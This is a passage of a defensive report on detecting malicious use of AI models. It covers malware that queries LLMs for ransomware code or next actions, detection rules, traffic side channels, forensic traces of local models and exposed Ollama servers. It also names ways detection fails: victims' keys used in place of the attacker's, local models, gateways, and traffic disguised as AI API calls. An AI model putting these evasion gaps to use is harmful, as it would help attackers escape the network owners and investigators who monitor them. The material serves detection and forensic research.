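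Mistakes are especially harmful when a provider bans keys as a group. If it wrongly links an honest company's 40 keys to an abusive network, the company loses all its access at once. Even a correct decision to ban a reseller cuts off its ordinary customers, who may not have known that their access was illegitimate and have no account with the provider through which to appeal.

### Stop the calls or keep watching?

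Disabling a key doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence of past calls, because the provider and the cloud host keep their logs separately from the key. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* recommends disabling the affected key, then preserving the provider's logs and sign-in records, and then finding out how the key leaked. Preserving these records is urgent when logs expire or an intruder can change their settings. Deleting an intruder's machines is riskier than disabling a key because the machines may contain the only copy of some files. Investigators should save a copy first.

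The harder decision is whether to leave access open to learn more. If a company disables only the first stolen credential it finds, the intruder learns that someone has noticed and may switch to one the company has not found. Watching the intruder briefly could reveal the other credentials, so that the company can disable them all together. This matters most when the intruder has already made a separate account, as in the case Google described in September. In Google's November study, another intruder disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

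But observation can be expensive. At $2,080 a minute, an extra hour of watching Jet Night's supplier would have cost the victim about $125,000, and Unit 42 says that victims have little chance of recovering such charges. Switching off the AI service itself often lets a company avoid the choice between watching the intruder and stopping the charges. It stops the calls whichever key the intruder uses, while investigators trace the remaining credentials. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using the service anyway, and the intruders had turned it on. Someone would still have to watch in case the intruder turned it on again.

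When a provider waits to cut off access, other people may be harmed. While Anthropic was investigating GTG-1002, every hour of access could have helped the operators break into another organisation. An immediate ban would have protected those targets from further use of Claude, but it would also have stopped Anthropic from observing the operation, perhaps before it had identified everyone it needed to warn.

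Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This was useful evidence that the accounts were working together to copy Claude's latest abilities. MiniMax also obtained answers from the new model during that time. Anthropic does not say how long it watched before it acted, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the evidence was worth the extra data that MiniMax collected.

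## How can calls to an AI service be found in software and network traffic?

An AI provider can cut off only the accounts it has identified. The owner of the computers or network that the calls come from can look for the calls without the provider's help, by searching programs for signs that they call a model and by watching the connections those programs make. This is especially useful against malware, because the victim usually can't see the attacker's account with the provider.

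### What a program needs to call a model

A program that calls a commercial model needs the service's address, a credential the service will accept and a prompt telling the model what to do. It may carry all three in its own file or obtain some of them later.

| Item | How a defender can search for it | Limits of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Look for providers' domain names in files and network lookups | A relay may have an unfamiliar name, and many harmless programs contain providers' names |
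| Credential | Look for text in the format of a provider's keys | The program may receive its key later or take one from the victim |
| Prompt | Extract text that reads like instructions to a model and judge its purpose | The text may be encoded, or part of it may arrive later |

Malware that gets new code from a model can change from one attack to the next, but an API key and prompt built into its file stay the same in every copy.

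SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, used this weakness in a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, *LABScon25 Replay*). The team wrote YARA rules, patterns that a scanner compares with file contents, for the key formats of different providers. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain an identifier written in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

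The rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were not malicious and had leaked a key, according to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025). A program that contains a key can probably call a model, but the key doesn't show what the calls are for. The team therefore also searched programs for built-in prompts and used a small language model to classify each prompt as malicious or not.

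This work uncovered MalTerminal, a Windows program whose operator chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program then requests the code from GPT-4. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* dates it to before November 2023 because it uses an interface that OpenAI has since deprecated. That would make it the earliest known malware of this kind. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security tests.

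Prompts can be misleading too, because a prompt about malware may belong to a defensive tool. The files found with MalTerminal included FalconShield, a scanner that prompts GPT to judge whether a piece of code is malicious. The hunt also can't measure how much AI-calling malware exists, because a program with no built-in key and no readable prompt would match neither search.

### The traces of LAMEHUG and PROMPTSPY

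Attackers did use LAMEHUG against real targets. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025, and Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro attribute it to the hacking group APT28. The malware arrived as an email attachment, sometimes disguised as an AI image generator. It sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API, and ran the Windows commands the model returned.

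Splunk, a company that makes software for searching security logs, found prompts and the address of the Hugging Face service in the files of different versions of the malware. One version also contained the username and password for the server that received stolen documents. Another stored its prompt in Base64, which hides the words from a simple text search but not from a scanner that decodes Base64. Splunk also intercepted the model's answers and used them to reconstruct the commands, which collected details of the computer and copied documents.

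Splunk published 14 detection rules for the LAMEHUG malware. Several look for the commands it runs, which administrators also use. Another looks for the AI call itself and raises an alert when Python, PowerShell or one of three other Windows programs looks up the domain name router.huggingface.co. A developer testing a Python script could trigger this alert. The rule could also miss LAMEHUG when the malware runs under its own program name, such as AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe, because that name is not on the rule's list.

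PROMPTSPY, a newer malware family, is an Android backdoor first identified by the security company ESET. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined it in May 2026 and found a built-in prompt, a module called "GeminiAutomationAgent" and the name of a specific Gemini model. The malware sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini's response specifies where to tap or swipe.

The built-in prompt in the PROMPTSPY malware gives the model a harmless role and asks it to calculate positions on the screen. A separate part of the program adds the actual goal. A classifier given only the built-in text might therefore label it benign. PROMPTSPY also has a default Gemini key that its operators can replace remotely, so a key found in the file may no longer be the one in use. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the malware, and found no apps containing it on Google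 Play.

### Malware without a key of its own

Searching for keys fails when malware uses the victim's key. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Windows framework that Talos, Cisco's security research team, found in use that October. It lets an attacker send stolen data directly from the victim's computer to an OpenAI model for analysis. If the attacker supplies no key, the malware reads one from the setting where OpenAI's customers often store it. OpenAI then bills the victim, and its log contains the victim's key.

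The log would also contain the victim's usual internet address, so a check for calls from unfamiliar networks would find nothing wrong. The best evidence is on the infected computer, where an unknown program has started contacting OpenAI.

Prompts can remain useful when keys change. Talos discovered another Windows program, CLOSEDQUORUM, with a search tool called CAIRN. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), CAIRN looks through file metadata for prompts, providers' addresses and code that coordinates model calls, without downloading or running the malware. It sorts the results into three tiers:

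1. Files that contain AI-related text.
2. Files with a combination of traces suggesting that the AI calls actually work.
3. Confirmed members of named malware families.

The malware CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini and counts their answers as votes on its next action, such as stealing data or making itself harder to remove. The copy that Talos found had placeholder API keys, so the researchers could examine its logic but could not confirm a real attack. They think its developer planned to add each customer's keys when building that customer's copy. If so, the keys would differ between copies, but the prompts might be the same.

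Revoking the keys would stop the voting, but it wouldn't disable every program of this type. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* describes malware that queries Grok and, according to its seller, switches to local rules when a call fails.

It is unclear how often malware that calls an AI model reaches real computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used a language model to write some of the code. The other five included conventional malware with AI-themed disguises. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while it ran.

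Unit 42 concludes that ordinary security tools already catch AI-related malware. But its data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, so it covers none of the later attacks. The data does suggest that counting files on VirusTotal greatly overstates the danger, because many of those files are research demonstrations or security tests.

### What an encrypted connection reveals

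AI services normally encrypt their connections with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, so someone watching the network can't read the prompt or the answer. They can usually still see the domain name a computer looks up, the internet addresses at both ends, when data is sent and how much. Some computers also encrypt their lookups, so the observer can't read the domain name from them.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, whose technical details differ between programs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes earlier research that used these details to find large numbers of bots posing as web browsers, because their handshakes matched those of simple programming libraries. The paper also cites a method that detects malicious bots from the handshake, but the method only separates bots from people and does not identify AI agents.

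At roughly four characters a token, the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day would upload about 160 MB of text and download about 8 MB. A network owner could see a new burst of data about every 43 seconds, day and night. The download could be much larger because a streamed answer wraps each piece of text in extra data, so traffic volume is only a rough guide to the number of tokens.

Packet sizes can reveal more. TLS hides what a message contains but not how long it is:

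size of encrypted message = size of original message + a small constant.

If a provider sends each token as soon as the model produces it, an observer can roughly count the tokens and estimate the length of each one. Researchers have used these lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of the answers.

### Can an observer tell what a conversation is about?

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether traffic patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, then tested the classifiers on versions not used in training.

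They scored each classifier by how accurate its alerts stayed as it caught more of the target conversations. A perfect score was 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71.2% for the most resistant, Amazon's Nova Lite. The paper's text puts those 17 above 98%, but its table shows only 12 above that level.

Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, a topic that would be far rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with one such conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could catch 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms.

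The test was too small to firmly support that projection. The published figures fit a test on about 2,340 innocent conversations, a fifth of those collected. At a detection rate of 50%, one false alarm among those 2,340 would cut the projected share of correct alerts from 100% to 10.5%, the figure the paper gives for several models. A classifier that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.13%. At that rate and a detection rate of 20%, more than 98% of its alerts would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection.

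Providers have since made this kind of analysis harder. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test with GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, this reduced a classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current techniques. Some providers send several tokens together. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the best classifier score for it was 83.5%. Both measures protect users' privacy, but grouping tokens also makes it harder for a network owner to estimate how much inference took place.

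### Can an observer recognise an agent?

Agents leave more varied traffic patterns than chatbots because they pause to use tools and may return files or images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier on the encrypted traffic between users and 50 specialised agents. The classifier measures the number of packets and the amount of data in successive time intervals. For example, an agent creating an image sends a short text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data.

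The classifier was 94.1% accurate at recognising which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing. It was 86.7% accurate at identifying the agent itself, with an F1 score of 0.866. When the test included agents absent from the classifier's training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. But Zhang and colleagues designed their prompts to trigger each agent's main function. If someone asked an email-writing agent a casual health question, the traffic would probably be less distinctive.

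The agents a person uses can also hint at their occupation. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time if the groups were equally common. An employer that monitors traffic to find unapproved agents could therefore learn more about its staff than it intended.

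An F1 score doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so these results can't show how many connections unrelated to AI a company would have to investigate. Both studies also started with traffic known to come from AI services, and neither tested whether a classifier could find it among video calls, file transfers and ordinary browsing. A company would probably identify the service by its domain name first and use timing or packet sizes only to learn more.

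### When is an AI call suspicious?

An AI call is most suspicious when it comes from a program or machine that has no need to make one. For example, the malware PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its own code, and its calls would stand out on a payroll server that runs no AI software. Google considered PROMPTFLUX still in development and unable to compromise a victim's computer.

A call to an AI model becomes weaker evidence of malware as more ordinary software uses AI. Suppose that one program in 10,000 on a company's computers is malware that calls a model. If one in 1,000 harmless programs also calls a model, about 9% of the programs that call one are malware. If one in five harmless programs does, the share falls to 0.05%, and an alert on every AI call would be almost useless.

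Blocking AI providers is rarely a solution because the company's own software may need them. For programs like CLOSEDQUORUM, Talos instead recommends looking for combinations of signs, according to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*. These include an unfamiliar Windows program contacting an AI provider and similar requests to several models within a short time. Each could be innocent. A developer comparing models, for example, would also send the same request to several. The signs are more convincing when the same program also injects code into other programs, a common malware technique.

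Attackers can also imitate AI traffic. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, found malware that exchanged data with its operators through a web address ending in "/v1/chat/completions". OpenAI introduced that ending for chat requests, and many other services have copied it. The server was on Tencent Cloud, and Akamai thinks the attackers chose the address to make the connection look like normal AI use.

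A normal request, however, includes a key, a model name and a list of messages, while these contained only an encoded string with details of the infected computer. The replies held encoded instructions for controlling it. Akamai compared the requests with traffic to 151 AI addresses used by its customers, and all of that traffic broadly followed the usual format. Akamai could not rule out a model behind the server, but the malware didn't need one to work.

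A detector that relied on the address would therefore have reported inference where there was probably none. Canale and Soulis improved their detector by checking the identity of the remote service. Here, that check would have shown a Tencent server instead of a known AI provider. It would be less useful against SesameOp, another backdoor that Akamai mentions, because its operators passed commands through OpenAI's API.

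A network owner who can't decrypt traffic would see only an encrypted connection to Tencent Cloud, not the end of the web address or the missing fields. To apply Akamai's test, the owner needs either a system that decrypts outgoing traffic or a record made on the computer before encryption. Decryption also exposes employees' legitimate prompts, which may contain confidential information.

### Gateways and local models

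When programs reach AI providers through a shared gateway, someone watching one computer's traffic sees a connection to the gateway but not which provider or model receives the request. Someone watching traffic between the gateway and the providers sees many users' requests coming from the gateway's address. Similarly, a lookup of router.huggingface.co would show that LAMEHUG had contacted Hugging Face, but not that it was using Qwen. A gateway may also regroup the pieces of an answer, so a classifier trained on direct connections might not recognise them.

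A company that runs its own gateway can recover much of this information from the gateway's logs. If all approved software uses the gateway, any direct connection to a provider is also unusual, however common AI is in the company. This helps detect malware such as NIK C2, which contacts OpenAI directly, but not malware that finds the gateway's address and credentials on an infected computer and uses them.

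If the model runs on the same machine as the program that calls it, there are no network connections to watch. Downloading the model may have caused one large transfer, but an observer could only have seen it by monitoring the network at the time.

PromptLock, an academic demonstration of ransomware, uses a local model. According to SonicWall, it sends built-in prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running such models. PromptLock would therefore need no provider's address or key, but a scanner could still find the prompts in its file. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed case of malware running its own model on a victim's computer. One difficulty is that the computer must be powerful enough.

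## What does a self-hosted model leave on the machine that runs it?

A self-hosted model creates no records at a provider, so most of the evidence is on the machine that runs it. Someone has to copy the weights there, load them into memory and start a program that answers requests. Each step leaves a trace, but how much remains afterwards depends heavily on the software.

Two forensic studies examined the most common programs. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), Murtuza installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems and compared copies of the disks from before and after. llama.cpp is the engine that runs the model in many local AI tools, including the other two. Ollama runs models as a background service that other programs can call, and LM Studio is a desktop program with its own chat window. In *LangurTrace* (2025), Jeong, Lee and Park tested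 Ollama, LM Studio and four similar programs on Windows 11.

### From download to use

| Step | Trace | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A large transfer, and often a record of it on the machine | The machine's record remains; the transfer itself shows only in network logs |
| Storage | Weight files, usually of several gigabytes | Remain |
| Starting the server | A running program, its libraries and an open local port | Program files remain; the port reopens when the program runs again |
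| Loading the model | Weights in GPU memory or main memory | Gone |
| Answering requests | Server logs, prompt histories and saved conversations | Remain, if the program wrote them to disk |

At 100 megabits a second, a 20 GB model takes about 27 minutes to download. Downloading a large video game would look similar, so the name of the source site is more informative than the size of the download. Ollama's server log lists the parts of each model it downloads, with their sizes and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file is altered. LM Studio keeps a separate download record that includes the model's web address.

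Weight files are easy to recognise once an investigator has access to the disk. Many local tools use a format called GGUF, whose files begin with those four letters. The start of the file also gives the model's architecture, its numerical precision and the longest text it can process. CraftedSignal, a feed of security briefs, describes a Windows detection for new files with extensions such as ".gguf" and ".safetensors", another common format. A search by extension alone would miss models that Ollama downloads from its own library, because Ollama names those files after their hashes, but searching file contents for the GGUF marker would find them. An investigator can also compare the hash with public model libraries to identify the exact model, although a customised copy won't match.

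The server program shows that someone prepared the machine for inference. On Linux, the installer for Ollama, one such program, creates a user account called "ollama" and a background service. Ollama normally listens on port 11434, a numbered channel that other programs use to reach it. An open port does not show that anyone has sent a request. If the port accepts connections from other computers, outsiders may be able to find it.

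An installed AI program is weaker evidence of local inference than a weight file. The hardware publication StorageReview (2026) points out that some products run on the user's machine but send every inference call to a company's cloud. Chatbox, which Jeong and colleagues tested, can use both local and commercial models. It records which model wrote each answer, so an investigator can often tell which kind was used.

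### How much memory does a model need?

A model's weights have to be in memory while it runs. The space they need is

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs 64 GB. Quantization reduces the precision of the weights to save space, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model needs 16 GB.

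Real files are slightly larger. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that the LAMEHUG malware called through Hugging Face, takes about 65 GB at 16 bits. A common 4-bit version takes 19.9 GB, or nearly 5 bits per parameter, because the format keeps some weights at higher precision and stores extra numbers for converting the rest.

The model also needs room for the key-value cache, which grows with every token of the input and the answer. For most current models, the cache takes

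bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

For each token, the model's cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 64 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. At two bytes per number, that comes to 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB, per token. One 21,000-token request from the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day needs about 5.5 GB of cache.

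| Memory | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by the formula | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Weights, actual file | About 65 GB | 19.9 GB |
| Cache for one 21,000-token request | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Actual weights plus cache | About 70.5 GB | 25.4 GB |

The serving program also needs some working memory. The 16-bit version would fit on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. The 4-bit version slightly exceeds the 24 GB on many high-end gaming cards, but would fit with shorter requests. Long requests can make the cache larger than the weights. At this model's limit of 131,072 tokens, the cache would take about 34 GB, even with 4-bit weights.

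How long a program holds this memory is a clue to how someone uses the model. By default, Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without a request. The example agent makes a request every 43 seconds, so the model would stay loaded day and night, whereas a person who asks a few questions would leave gaps long enough for it to unload. But some server programs, such as vLLM, reserve most of the GPU's memory when they start and keep it whether or not requests arrive. Memory use then shows that the server is running but not how busy it is.

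Video editing, scientific simulation and AI training can also hold tens of gigabytes of GPU memory for hours. The machine's owner can rule these out by checking which program is using the memory and which files it has open. Ruling them out is harder for someone who can see only the GPU's readings.

### Model files compared with malware

The March 2026 IAPS report on highly autonomous agents compared the sizes of AI models with those of well-known malware. The last column below divides each size by the size of the main installer for WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017.

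| File | Approximate size | Multiple of WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, 16-bit | 812 GB | 226,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 16-bit | 65 GB | 18,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 4-bit | 19.9 GB | 5,500 |
| Llama-2 7B, 4-bit | 3.83 GB | 1,060 |
| Volt Typhoon malware | 6.25 MB | 1.7 |
| WannaCry installer | 3.6 MB | 1 |
| Stuxnet | 0.5 MB | 0.14 |

An attacker who wanted to run a capable model inside a victim's network would have to move and store far more data than usual. IAPS concludes that the file sizes, GPU activity and stored files would give defenders clearer signals than conventional malware does. The signals would be weaker in a company that regularly moves very large files.

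The size difference also makes it less likely that the model will be on the victim's machine. IAPS expects most attackers to keep a large model on their own infrastructure and put only a small program inside the victim's network. That program would be no larger than ordinary malware, but it would have to communicate with the model. A search of the victim's disks for weight files would then find nothing, even if an AI agent had run the whole attack.

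IAPS thinks models with 1 to 10 billion parameters would be more practical to run on a victim's computer. Even these may be too large for many industrial control systems. An attacker would also risk losing the model to the defenders, who could study it.

### Recovering requests and conversations

Weight files show that a machine could have run a model. An investigator needs usage records to find out whether the model ran and what people asked it.

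Murtuza entered ten prompts into each of the three programs on both operating systems, shut the machines down normally and searched the disks. The results differed widely:

- LM Studio had saved every prompt and answer, with times, the model's name and its settings.
- Ollama had saved every prompt typed into its own command line, but none of the answers. It had not saved prompts that other programs sent through its API in this file.
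- llama.cpp kept no conversation file. The operating system's command history contained prompts that were part of the command that started the program, but prompts typed after it had started left nothing on disk.

Ten prompts are enough to show what each program saves under these conditions, but they are weak evidence of what would remain on a machine after months of use. Command histories, for example, have a limited length, so old entries eventually disappear.

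The gap in Ollama's prompt history matters most for agents, which usually call a model through its API. Ollama's server log partly fills this gap. According to Jeong and colleagues, it records each call's type, time, duration, success and caller address. The example agent would leave about 2,000 entries a day, much like those in a provider's log. Jeong and colleagues do not list token counts or prompts among the log's contents. If the server handles one request at a time, an investigator could add up the durations to find how long the model was busy, then use the machine's speed, if known, to estimate the most tokens it could have produced. Murtuza notes that the log may also capture prompts and answers if the user turns on more detailed logging.

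LM Studio may keep better records of automated use. Murtuza describes an internal history that records every inference request, including requests from scripts, which never appear in the chat window. Its individual files can exceed 500 MB under heavy use. Murtuza is less consistent about the program's other logs. The text describes server logs that LM Studio saves by month, but the summary table lists only a live stream that disappears unless someone saves it, so an investigator should check the version on the machine.

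Prompts that never reach the disk may still be in memory. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* examined copies of a computer's memory made after someone queried DeepSeek-R1 through Ollama, and found that they could contain readable text from the queries. Restarting the machine normally destroys this evidence, but part of it may survive in the file that the operating system uses when memory runs short. Murtuza recommends searching that file. An investigator who finds llama.cpp running should therefore copy the memory before switching the machine off.

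Murtuza suggests that a suspect who chose llama.cpp over LM Studio may have wanted to leave fewer traces. The choice is weak evidence of this at best, because many developers use llama.cpp for its speed and flexibility.

### What survives deletion?

Jeong and colleagues downloaded models, held conversations and uploaded files, then deleted half of everything through each program's menus. The table shows how many deleted items their own software, also called LangurTrace, recovered.

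| Program | Records of deleted models | Deleted chat items | Deleted uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | Not applicable |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chatbox | Not applicable | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Overall, the software recovered records of 20 of the 25 deleted models but only 79 of the 250 deleted chat items. An investigator can therefore often show that a deleted model was once on the machine, but is less likely to recover the deleted conversations that show what it was used for. LM Studio's download record, for example, keeps a deleted model's address and hash, so an investigator may be able to download an identical copy.

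Some evidence survives by accident. Jan's log contained whole conversations and even users' API keys for commercial services. Chatbox backed up its conversations periodically, so some, but not all, deleted chats survived. Jeong and colleagues tested versions from early 2025, and a software update could change either behaviour.

Other methods might recover more. Jeong and colleagues did not examine memory or Windows' automatic backups, or search unused disk space for deleted data. Murtuza calls LM Studio's deleted conversations "highly recoverable" from that space but reports no recovery rate. A modern laptop's solid-state drive often clears data soon after it is deleted, so the zero recovery rate that Jeong and colleagues found may be closer to what an investigator would get.

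Murtuza also found that LM Studio makes its own copies of the text in documents that a user attaches to a chat. These copies can remain after the original document is gone. They could be more useful than the chat itself to a company investigating whether an employee gave confidential files to a local model.

Missing records are weak evidence that nobody used a model. The person who runs the model usually controls the logs and can delete them or send them elsewhere. If the disk is encrypted and the machine is off, an investigator without the key can't read any of these files. Murtuza assumed an investigator with full access and a suspect who did not use such protection.

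### What can a cloud host see of a rented machine?

On a rented machine, the customer usually controls the operating system and can find all the traces described above. The cloud host normally doesn't log in to the customer's system, but it has rental records and knows how much storage the account used and how much data went in and out.

Suppose the example agent's operator rents a machine with an 80 GB GPU and runs the 16-bit model on it. The host could see a 65 GB download, after which the machine runs day and night. If the agent runs on the same machine, its requests to the model never cross the host's network. If the agent runs elsewhere, the host could see the same regular bursts of traffic that a network owner would. Regular small requests and replies fit inference better than training, but many other online services produce them too.

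The host could technically see more on most rented machines. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical computer among several customers, and whoever controls it can usually read a customer's memory. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them. It protects stored files from the host only if the customer alone has the key.

With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the hypervisor can't obtain, and some recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the model as it runs. The host then can't read the weights, prompts or answers, but it can still see rental records, traffic volumes and power use. Confidential computing can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software that a machine started. A customer who wanted to prove what it was running could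 share the attestation without revealing any prompts.

When the customer ends the rental, the logs and weights usually disappear with the rented disk unless someone saved a copy. The host's billing records last longer. Neither forensic study tested rented servers, so the studies' recovery rates may not apply there.

If the operator owns the machine, no cloud host has even those records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues are even more concerned about sophisticated attacks from such private infrastructure than about attacks that use models in the cloud. The machine may hold excellent traces, but only someone with access to it, such as police with a warrant, can use them.

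### Small models and ordinary processors

A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up less than 4 GB, about as much as a long high-definition film, so neither the download nor the file would stand out on a laptop. An investigator can still search for the file format and the program that uses it. This is harder on a phone, where each app usually keeps its data in a private area that other apps can't read. Neither forensic study tested phones.

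A self-hosted model doesn't need a GPU. llama.cpp was originally designed for ordinary processors, and Murtuza reports that it can run on machines with as little as 6 GB of memory. A defender who monitors only GPUs would miss this use, although the weight files and memory use would remain as traces.

Ordinary processors do limit how much inference can take place. To write each token, a typical model has to read all its weights from memory, so for one request at a time

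maximum tokens per second = memory speed / size of weights.

A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could write at most 5 tokens a second with the 19.9 GB version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The example agent writes 2 million tokens a day, which would take the laptop at least 4.6 days. With the 3.83 GB Llama-2 model, the writing alone would take at least 21 hours, leaving under three hours to read 40 million tokens of input. An investigator could rule out the laptop as the source of the agent's whole workload, at least with these models, but some newer models use only part of their weights for each token and could run faster. The laptop could easily handle a lighter workload, such as writing a few hundred fraudulent emails a day.

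### Machines that already run AI

Weight files, an open Ollama port and a busy GPU may all be normal on a developer's workstation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that malicious agents may blend in with the legitimate AI tools on a network. The owner can check the machine against a list of approved models and programs, but this detects an intruder only if they add something that isn't on the list.

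Malware could use a model that the owner has already installed, which would leave no new download, weight file or server on the machine. PromptLock, the ransomware demonstration that sends prompts through an Ollama-compatible interface, shows how this might work. The server log would contain the extra requests but would not show whether malware or the owner's own tools sent them, because Ollama normally records the same local address for every program on the machine. The time and number of the requests might look unusual, and the machine's security software might show which program made them.

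Some computers have a language model that their owner never chose to install. Google Chrome can download a small version of Gemini, and Apple and Microsoft include models in some versions of their operating systems. These models may use different file formats and run on a separate AI chip, so searches for GGUF files or GPU activity could miss them. IAPS expects malicious local models to become harder to distinguish from legitimate ones as more devices run small models. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar model should first check which program installed it, because it may have come with a browser update.

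## What can outsiders see of self-hosted models on the internet?

Most traces of a self-hosted model stay on the machine that runs it, but some model servers answer anyone who connects over the internet. Researchers find these servers by scanning, or trying public internet addresses one after another. They also set up decoy servers and record who tries to use them.

### Why some servers answer strangers

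By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on its own machine, and it has no built-in password check. To use the model from another computer, an owner can change one setting so that the server accepts outside connections. If no firewall blocks those connections, anyone on the internet can list and run the models. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual instructions for running Ollama in a container, an isolated package for software, can have the same effect.

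According to Hammouchi and Lenzini's *InferD* (2026), developers of AI servers tend to assume a trusted network and leave the owner to provide one. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama's maintainers have made clear they don't plan to add authentication, so this is unlikely to change soon for Ollama.

### What a scanner can learn

One request to an open Ollama server returns the names, sizes and numerical precision of its installed models. Another returns the models currently in memory, as insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains. An installed model shows only that the machine could run inference, but one in memory suggests that someone used it recently, because Ollama soon unloads idle models. Neither list shows how many requests the server handled or what they were for.

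Some other programs reveal more. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) reports a scan of about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of self-hosted AI software. 59% of those running llama.cpp's server were open, and all of the open ones showed the model's name and hardware details. About 37% also showed the state of current jobs, which is direct evidence of inference.

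Some open AI servers pass requests to commercial providers instead of running the model themselves. Fishbein found that about 24% of the open servers running LocalAI, a similar program, did this using the owner's keys. A scan that included them would overcount self-hosted models, and a stranger who used one would add to the owner's token bill.

Databases link a server's internet address to an approximate location and a network owner, such as a cloud host. This information rarely identifies the server's owner, although the cloud host could look up its customer. Researchers estimate uptime by repeating the scan and counting how often the same address responds.

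### How many servers are there?

Published counts differ by a factor of about 30. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) reports the highest figure for Ollama, which comes from the security company Cyera. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found a similar number of services, but across 15 kinds of software.

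Two long scans help explain the differences. Xu and colleagues checked Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Censys also published a one-day count in *Ollama Drama* (2025).

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
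| Xu and colleagues | Addresses seen at least once in a year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses on an average day | 13,254 |
| Censys | Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same, without suspected decoys | About 10,600 |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers without authentication, February 2026 | 12,269 |

The long scans give high totals because servers come and go. In the year-long scan, 26.4% of addresses answered on only one day, and half answered on five days or fewer. On a typical day, about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. A total of 150,000 or more therefore overstates how many servers are available at once.

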